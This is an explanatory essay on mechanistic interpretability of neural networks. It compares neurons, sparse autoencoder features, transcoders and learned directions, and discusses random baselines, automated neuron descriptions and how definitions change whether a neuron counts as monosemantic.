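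Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers then added LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and the loss in performance disappeared. To test whether the neurons were more interpretable, they compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each model. Evaluators, who did not know which model a neuron came from, spent a minute or two on the texts that activated it most. They marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

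Elhage and colleagues worried that the improvement was partly an illusion. SoLU shrinks a spread-out signal, but if no concentrated signal is present, LayerNorm can enlarge it again. Researchers who look at activations before LayerNorm would see interpretable neurons and miss the spread-out signals. One member of the team examined a neuron for the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand. After LayerNorm, many more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded.

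They took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because the models improved once signals spread over many neurons could get through. But LayerNorm can also make training easier, which is why they first added it. They later lost confidence in the readability test as well, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to what it does when it fires weakly.

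Anthropic researchers eventually gave up on this approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, the paper considers one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that fires on both.

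This example weakens the usual inference from mixed neurons to superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions further causes of polysemanticity, including noise and sparse regularisation, so evidence that features are spread over many neurons has to come from finding the directions themselves.

### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that copies a layer's activations x by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number f_i says how active one learned feature is:

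f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

copy of x = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here w_i detects the feature, and d_i is its direction, with length 1. The constants b and c_i are also learned. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

squared error of the copy + λ × (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term penalizes inaccurate copies. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i. The SAE learns its features without labels, and researchers name them afterwards by running it on a lot of text, much as they would name neurons.

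They applied this to a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, training SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096. One of the researchers then scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The sample included weak activations as well as strong ones, which avoids the main fault of the SoLU test. A score above 8 meant that a feature or neuron was quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even guess what the neuron represented. In an automated test, the language model Claude was given a description of when a feature or neuron was active and had to pick out the tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

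Someone looking only at neurons could miss a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity matched the feature's most closely responded to many non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of what activated it. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The most similar feature in a second model, trained from a different random start, also responded to Arabic script.

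I think this is the best evidence for the view.

This evidence covers both what the feature responds to and what the network uses it for, and the SAE never saw the model's outputs during training. The ratings are weaker evidence, because an SAE with eight times as many features as there are neurons can give each feature a narrower role, which is easier to describe. The advantage also extends beyond tiny models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features significantly more interpretable on average.

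### Are the learned directions the network's own?

An SAE never copies the activations exactly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the copy from their main SAE, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from its MLP layer. With a much larger SAE, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the share of the layer they understood, because the remainder may consist of a great many rare features.

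Even an SAE that copied the activations more accurately might not find the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four types of SAE they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the true features. On activations from real models, they compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing a model's behaviour. High ratings therefore do not show that an SAE has found the network's own features. This makes the general comparison between features and neurons much less persuasive, but it does not overturn the Arabic result,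 which rests on more than a rating.

The features also depend on the size of the SAE. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 they found more still. They explain this feature splitting by proposing that the network has clusters of very similar features, which a small SAE summarises and a large one separates. That is plausible, and the third base64 feature did turn out to follow a real distinction. But there is still no obvious SAE size that gives the definitive set of features.

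Absorption is a more serious problem. An SAE might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the penalty is higher when both are. Training can reduce the penalty by adding the "begins with S" direction to the "snake" feature and switching the general feature off for that word. The general feature then looks like a detector for words that begin with S but misses some of them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents this in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models. Adjusting the training settings helped only partly, and no SAE identified first letters as well as a simple probe. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes addressing absorption by arranging features in a hierarchy.

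Another complaint is that SAE features make it harder to trace a computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note that a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They instead use transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few neurons are active at once. In a test with known answers (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026), transcoders came closer than SAEs to the vectors that the layer used.

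Transcoders have also produced evidence that favours neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". When researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start, the features that change are mostly the ones that do not line up with neurons. Learned features still score as more interpretable than neurons overall, but the most reproducible ones are often close to neurons in the original network.

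### The benchmark comparison

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested whether SAE features are better than plain coordinates for locating a known variable. If certain features carry a city's country, copying their values from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris should change the answer to "Japan" when the question is about the country, and change nothing when it is about the language. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the expected effect.

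For SAE features and plain coordinates alike, a training procedure chose which ones to swap. A third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), used labelled examples to learn new directions for each variable. These are the scores for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers:

| Variable | DAS | Plain coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Position of that answer in the list | 76 | 63 | 54 |
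| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 |
| Language of a city | 62 | 54 | 53 |

Mueller and colleagues summarise this by saying that SAE features are no better than "neurons", but they use that word for any coordinate of a hidden vector. In these tasks the coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the result is not evidence in favour of MLP neurons. It still counts against SAEs, which are supposed to improve on such coordinates.

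DAS did best on all five variables, which suggests that the useful directions usually don't line up with single neurons, as the directions view predicts. But DAS had an advantage as the only method that could use labels to construct its directions. It can only find a variable that someone already knows to look for, whereas SAEs were appealing because they might reveal features nobody had thought of.

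Even the best directions may only approximate features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, methods that used nonlinear functions to locate variables did substantially better. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives one reason directions could be inadequate. Scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction can switch later neurons on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths.

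## The case that labels and probes have not shown how networks work

The defenders of neurons and of directions rely on much the same kind of evidence. They collect the inputs that activate a unit, and a person or a language model describes what those inputs have in common. Other researchers argue that this evidence is weaker than either side supposes, that the same methods give convincing descriptions where there is little to find, and that even a correct description of every unit would not explain how a model works.

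### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each sentence into 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. In text from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

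To see how common this was, the researchers drew sets of ten sentences from four text collections. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
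| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and share a topic. The same was probably true of the top images for a random direction in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. The four collections also lie in different regions of BERT's space, so each has its own set of neighbouring sentences. Annotators also differed, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another finding 1.6.

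Neurons did keep some meaning across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. A token's frequency would rise or fall steadily through all five by chance in 1.7% of cases (2 of 120 orders). Within a single collection, it did so for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and token. In about 1.6% of pairs, it moved steadily in the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. These tokens were mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", and had little to do with the patterns in the top sentences.

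These 768 numbers are coordinates of BERT's final state, which has no privileged basis, so their tie with random directions is weak evidence about MLP neurons. But the warning about relying on one collection of texts applies to MLP neurons too.

Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. In response, they look at what a neuron contributes to the output, and find that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector is the same in every text, so this method should depend less on which texts are chosen, although the 1% figure still comes from a sample.

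### Readable features in untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each region has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing a thousand regions will produce about fifty false alarms.

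*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for cases where researchers run a full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. In one example, a BERT with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this to some extent. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations, but it would not help with effects that are far above chance yet no larger than in a random network.

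SAEs are an example of this harder problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer networks.

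A network that has learned nothing can have readable features because it still processes the same token in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" without the network having learned anything about days. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In random networks, they kept responding to one or a few tokens. Descriptions of these features could be accurate while describing only the input text rather than anything the network had learned.

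This makes average interpretability scores poor evidence for the directions view. It is less of a problem for the best individual cases, such as the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues tested by removing it. Removing a feature from a random network could not make it worse at predicting Arabic, because it cannot predict Arabic in the first place.

Neuron descriptions also need to be checked against neurons with random weights. Such a neuron will respond strongly to some arbitrary list of tokens, and a description listing them could predict its activations quite well. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't show that training gave a neuron its meaning.

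### Choosing a baseline

A random baseline applies the same method to something that lacks the property in question. What researchers should randomise depends on what they are claiming:

| Claim | Baseline | If the baseline does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that activate a unit share a pattern | Inputs drawn at random | Annotators would have found a pattern anyway |
| Neurons are better units than other directions | Random directions in the same layer | The neuron axes are not special |
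| An SAE has found meaningful directions | An SAE with fixed random directions | The score does not depend on finding the right directions |
| The network learned the feature | The same network with random weights | The feature comes from the input or the architecture |
| A particular block computes the feature | The same network with only that block randomised | The feature was available without that block's training |
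| A probe reads a property that the network represents | The same probe trained on shuffled labels | The probe is fitting noise |

Many of these checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that rotating a layer's activations takes at most one run of the network, and that twenty random versions are enough for a conventional significance test, since a real result that beats all twenty has a p-value of 1/21, just under 5%.

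Korznikov and colleagues tested restricted SAEs that scored almost as well for interpretability as fully trained ones. This near-tie is less damaging to SAEs than a tie with purely random directions would be, because the restricted version that came closest could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random start. A direction of length 1 turned that far has a component of 0.8 along its random start and can have a component of 0.6 along whatever direction it needs to learn. Random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 0.6 is far more alignment than chance would give.

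Tigges and colleagues address the criticism by including random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons do in circuits. These baselines are the right comparison for their claim that neurons are natural units, because neurons would not be special if arbitrary directions had equally few and equally clear roles. Like the rotation test in Network Dissection, this comparison does not include SAE features or other learned directions.

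Another of their tests is easier to pass. A judge model used a neuron's description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but it only had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. A description as vague as "legal language" might be enough for that. The test of 200 neurons from Cammarata's essay was harder in this respect, because it included texts that resembled the activating ones but should not activate the neuron.

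### Inputs that the tests leave out

Each description of neuron 221 worked for one collection and failed for the next. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar worry about Goodfire's results. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, so descriptions of neurons need to hold for unusual inputs as well as ordinary text.

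The post proposes testing these descriptions on several kinds of text: new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, documents that developers give special weight in training, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests checking whether the explanation helps you predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would. The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to run these tests but no evidence that the descriptions would fail them.

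A description of a neuron can have high average accuracy and still miss a rare but important trigger. Suppose a neuron fires on the topic in its description in one passage in a thousand, and on a phrase that disables a safeguard in one passage in ten million. A description that omits the phrase would be correct for about 99.99% of the neuron's firings, and a researcher would have to read about 10,000 of them to expect to see one caused by the phrase.

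One result from Tigges and colleagues does go beyond the texts they had collected. AI agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions had captured something general about what drives these neurons. But an agent that follows a description will write text that fits it, so this test is unlikely to uncover a second trigger that the description omits. The same paper documents a neuron with a second role, a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode.

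SAEs have this problem too. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data in which some features were much more common than others. Even the best SAE recovered only 43% of the features, and all four types of SAE recovered almost only the most common ones.

### From named parts to an explanation

Even if every label were correct, the labels would not show how the labelled parts work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability research with neuroscience, where finding cells that respond to faces did not explain how the brain recognises a face. In artificial networks, too, a neuron's selectivity for a class proved a poor guide to its importance.

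Showing that a part matters does not reveal what it does either. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers at first and then recovers. The brief silencing disrupts other circuits that receive signals from the region, so the region looks more essential to singing than it is. Hu and colleagues note that language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove a component. They recommend stating exactly what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same when someone interferes with it.

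Researchers also have to find out how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse prepares a movement, a motor area on both sides of its brain is active. If researchers briefly silence one side, its activity soon returns to the pattern it would have had, but this does not happen if they silence both sides. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which labels for individual cells would not have revealed.

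Some work on neurons comes close to showing how a network works. Olah and colleagues understood the curve detectors in InceptionV1 well enough to set their weights by hand, and Tigges and colleagues traced what drives a neuron and how later neurons use its output. But knowing that a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel does not explain how the model arrived at that name.

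Three well-known researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay had brought such explanations much closer, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

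Cammarata replied that his news was not a full solution, and that he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on language models. Their paper came out on 10 November, three weeks after the article. It partly answers the charge that the essay was only a hunch, though Cammarata had himself described the essay in similar terms, as a working hypothesis. It is a weaker answer to Potts's other point, because most of its evidence concerns individual neurons, with two case studies of circuits.

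Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand, so I would not put much weight on Hilton's exact figure. But he could be right that they understand little even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in which the one in the earlier layer could influence the one in the later layer. Most of those influences are probably negligible on any given input, but researchers could label every neuron and still not know which influences matter.

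## Does a neuron respond to one thing?

In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata found about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in a newer model have one main job. Neurons may have become easier to interpret, but the tools for describing them also improved, and the two figures are based on different criteria for success.

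### Explain, simulate and score

OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) has 307,200 MLP neurons, too many for people to describe one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe them. The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). For each neuron, they then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number next to every token showing how strongly the neuron activated on it, and asked for a short description.

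To score the description, they used GPT-4 again as a simulator. It saw the description and some new excerpts, but not the neuron's activations, and had to guess the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the description is "words about deadlines":

| Token | Reports | are | always | due | Monday |
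|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Simulator's guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation here is 0.875. The simulator missed "Monday" but found the strongest token, which counts for most of the score. The square of the correlation, about 77%, is the share of the variation that the guesses account for.

Most of the real descriptions did far worse. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the model, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.151, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test, in which a neuron should activate on all text that refers to the described concept and on no other text. Even the most confident of GPT-4's descriptions had high error rates.

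A low score can mean that the neuron responds to a mixture of things, that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that the simulator applied a good description badly. OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that scores rose when it looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. The layout of the prompt was a smaller problem. When Lee and colleagues replaced the long lists of numbers with plain text and a list of the most active tokens, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4.

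### One neuron, five descriptions

A year later, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, treated the two poles of each neuron separately. Their main improvement was to write many descriptions for each pole and keep the one that scored best on new text. For one neuron in the last layer, five of these attempts show how much that can matter:

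| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The neuron responds to a pattern of letters. Its top excerpts are in English, Russian and Italian, on subjects from company filings to black holes, so anyone who looked for a shared topic would call it polysemantic. A researcher who had only one of the three worst descriptions would have concluded that the neuron had no interpretable meaning.

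For the final database, the team generated 25 descriptions of each pole. They tested each description on 20 new excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and 5 random ones. Prompting a large model to simulate every description would have taken too long, so they trained a smaller model to do it.

Choi and colleagues also compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, who wrote about three for each of 100 neurons and could see how they scored. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, without special training, the same descriptions averaged 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions therefore did at least as well as the expert's with either simulator, but the scores depended heavily on which simulator was used. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and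 activations that make no sense to people.

Most of the test excerpts activated the neuron strongly, so these scores reveal little about its weaker activations. Yet the team sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Main jobs

Cammarata's 90% comes from what he calls preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He and his colleagues estimate that another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand about 2% to 4%. Poles with one main job often have small related offshoots, so fewer than 90% respond to exactly one thing.

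He puts little weight on the exact number, and kept it in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. The number depends on the layer, on how weak an activation one includes, and on what one counts as a single thing. In the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures. That estimate considers only strong activations and comes from small samples.

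The 97% and the 90% measure different things. A neuron could respond to two related things, such as ships and harbours, without being an arbitrary mixture. The 97% may be more relevant to someone deciding whether to study neurons or train an SAE, because Cammarata's objection to superposition was that it would make the combinations arbitrary. But someone who wants to know what a neuron's activation means on a particular text would still have two possible answers, even if they are related.

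### Modes

Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's computational roles instead of the topics it fires on. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron when it fires and which later neurons use its output. They call each such pattern a subcircuit, and each group of similar subcircuits a *mode*. Suppose a neuron fires on both "Denver" and a list of ski resorts. The two kinds of text belong to one mode if similar earlier neurons drive the neuron in both cases and later neurons use its output to identify the text as being about Colorado.

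Most of the neurons studied had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. The remaining neurons had a small number of important modes.

This way of counting makes sense if the aim is to understand a computation, since texts that look unrelated to a reader may have the same role in the network. But we still have to decide what counts as the same role. Different earlier neurons presumably drive the neuron that contributes "John" in texts about password cracking and in texts about the fourth Gospel, but its contribution is the same in both. A method could therefore find two modes if it gave more weight to the neuron's inputs, or one if it gave more weight to its output.

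*NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break down what activates a neuron into simple components of meaning, group these into modes, and revise each description using the neuron's activations. Its modes are groups of meanings rather than subcircuits, but like Tigges and colleagues, it describes a neuron with a short list. It presents the need for such a list as a sign of widespread polysemanticity, whereas Tigges and colleagues present a short list as evidence that neurons are a workable unit. The two could agree about what a particular neuron does and differ only over what to call it.

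### Testing a description by what it repairs

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, instead of describing it from a few excerpts. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and agents could write text that activated the neuron very strongly. However, a description could pass both tests and still leave out one of a neuron's roles.

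Their simulation test is more demanding. As in the 2023 method, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers then measured how well these guesses could replace the neuron's real activations. Removing a neuron makes the language model's predictions slightly worse, and putting back simulated activations should undo some of the damage. The simulated activations recovered 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the model's loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of this was repairable, the simulated activations would recover about 0.006.

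The repair test counts an error more heavily when the model's predictions depend on it, whereas an ordinary correlation treats all errors of the same size alike, even those on unimportant tokens. The test therefore gives evidence about two of the senses in which a neuron can carry a feature: what the neuron responds to and what the network uses it for.

But the 73% applies only to high activations. Tigges and colleagues say neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile, at the positive end, or below the 3rd, at the negative end. They justify this focus with a separate experiment in which removing most of the weaker activations did only modest damage. That supports leaving out weak activations when explaining the model's typical predictions, but it does not show that the description would fit them.

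### Splitting a unit into its sources

If a unit combines several concepts, it may be possible to separate them by looking at where its input comes from. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this without changing what the network computes. Suppose a unit in an image model adds up signals for fur, strings and brightness, with weights 2, 2 and 1. A picture of a dog and a picture of a violin can then produce the same total from different sources:

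| Picture | Fur | Strings | Brightness | Total | "Dog" subunit | "Violin" subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

DUNE collects the image regions that activate the unit most and calculates how much each input contributed to each activation. Fur, strings and brightness contribute 6, 0 and 1 for the dog, and 0, 6 and 1 for the violin. A clustering method groups regions with similar contributions and determines the number of groups. DUNE then creates a subunit for each group, and the subunits always add up to the original unit. The dog subunit gets the whole weight for fur, the violin subunit gets the whole weight for strings, and they share the weight for brightness equally.

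Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, with eight times as many subunits as original units. For one measure, they checked how similar the model's representations were for the 100 images that activate each unit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 36 for the original units and 65 for the subunits. For another, they chose one concept for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations across the whole test set, including weak ones. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was about 0.10 for the original units and 0.34 for the subunits. Five of the seven types of SAE they tested also beat the original units on both measures, but these five reduced the model's accuracy, while DUNE left it unchanged.

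There are two problems with using these results as strong evidence that single neurons mix concepts. The layer that DUNE splits in this experiment has 3,072 inputs, matching the width of the model's MLPs, and 768 outputs, matching the width of the residual stream. The units it splits therefore appear to be coordinates of what an MLP adds to the stream, while the MLP's neurons are the inputs that DUNE sorts into groups. We would expect these units to be mixed, since there is no reason for a coordinate of the stream to have a meaning of its own.

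The other problem is that a narrower unit will usually look more coherent even if the original responded to one thing. A car detector might receive signals from neurons for wheels and for windows. Splitting it by source could produce one subunit for side views and another for front views, each with more uniform images than the original, even though "car" described the original well. The groups also have to be unrelated to count as evidence of polysemanticity. They do look unrelated for some of the units DUNE shows as examples, but the average scores do not measure this.

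### A network with readable neurons by design

*Sparse Transformer* studies a language model built to have readable neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained the five-layer model on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but for each token the network keeps only the eight largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero.

The neurons' readability was tested on a random sample of 100. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most. Using only that description, it then predicted which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

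| Network | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight neurons on at a time | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |

The sparse network scored 0.866, and the ordinary network with the same loss scored 0.605. Guessing would score 0.5, so the sparse network was about three and a half times as far above chance. Width alone does not explain the difference, since the ordinary network with 8,192 neurons scored only 0.667.

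In small ordinary language models, a single description often does a poor job of predicting when a neuron is active. Tigges and colleagues report 95% on a similar-looking test, but they studied a far larger model, and their descriptions came from agents that had experimented on the neurons. The sparse network's test also included some weak activations, although stronger ones were more likely to be chosen. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

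To study what happens when a layer has fewer neurons, the researchers also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of the sparse network's layers, which had eight times as many. Each neuron in the smaller layer combined about 150 of the original ones. One responded to "own" (often followed by a body part), "they" (by a verb), "together" (by words such as "again") and "upon" (by an expression of time).

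This conflicts with Cammarata's claim that a network with fewer neurons learns coarser concepts instead of packing unrelated ones together. But the smaller layer had to copy an existing computation with all its fine distinctions, so it could not replace several kinds of car with one general car neuron without making errors. When Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 to ten neurons, he retrained the network on its original task, so it was free to learn coarser concepts. Together, the experiments suggest that a shortage of neurons can produce neurons that mix unrelated concepts when the task doesn't allow coarser ones. They don't show how often this is true of ordinary training.

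### One neuron, nine verdicts

The effect of definitions is easiest to see on a single neuron. One of Cammarata's examples responds strongly to the Titanic. Its weaker activations bring in stories of other voyages, along with steam engines and other technology of the period. The counts below are invented, but they follow that pattern. Suppose the neuron's highest activation is 10, and a researcher sorts 1,000 of its firings by strength and topic:

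| Activation | Titanic | Other voyages | Technology of the period | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 7 | 60 | 110 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 to 4 | 45 | 285 | 220 | 150 |

The researcher decides that a neuron is monosemantic if one concept covers at least 90% of its firings. That rule sounds precise, but the answer still depends on which firings count and how broad the concept may be:

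| Firings included | "The Titanic" | "Sea voyages" | "Voyages and technology of the steamship era" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and above | 95%, yes | 100%, yes | 100%, yes |
| 4 and above | 52%, no | 90%, yes | 97%, yes |
| 1 and above | 20%, no | 60%, no | 84%, no |

The same neuron is monosemantic in five of the nine cases. None of the answers involves a mistake about what activates it.

Better tools could change the table again, since many of the real Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated firings turned out to come just before the word "boat". If 100 of the 160 firings under "something else" also came just before "boat", the broadest concept could be extended to include them. It would then cover 94% of all firings, and the bottom right-hand answer would change to yes. Whether this would make the concept too broad is again a matter of judgement.

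The form of the cutoff matters too. Tigges and colleagues use percentiles, but a researcher could instead keep every token on which the activation exceeds half the neuron's maximum. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, its top 3% of tokens includes 29 on which it barely responds for every one on which it fires. The same percentile cutoff leaves out most of the firings of a neuron that fires on a fifth of all tokens. Cammarata is wary of using a single standard for all neurons and would rather be guided by each neuron's own range of activations.

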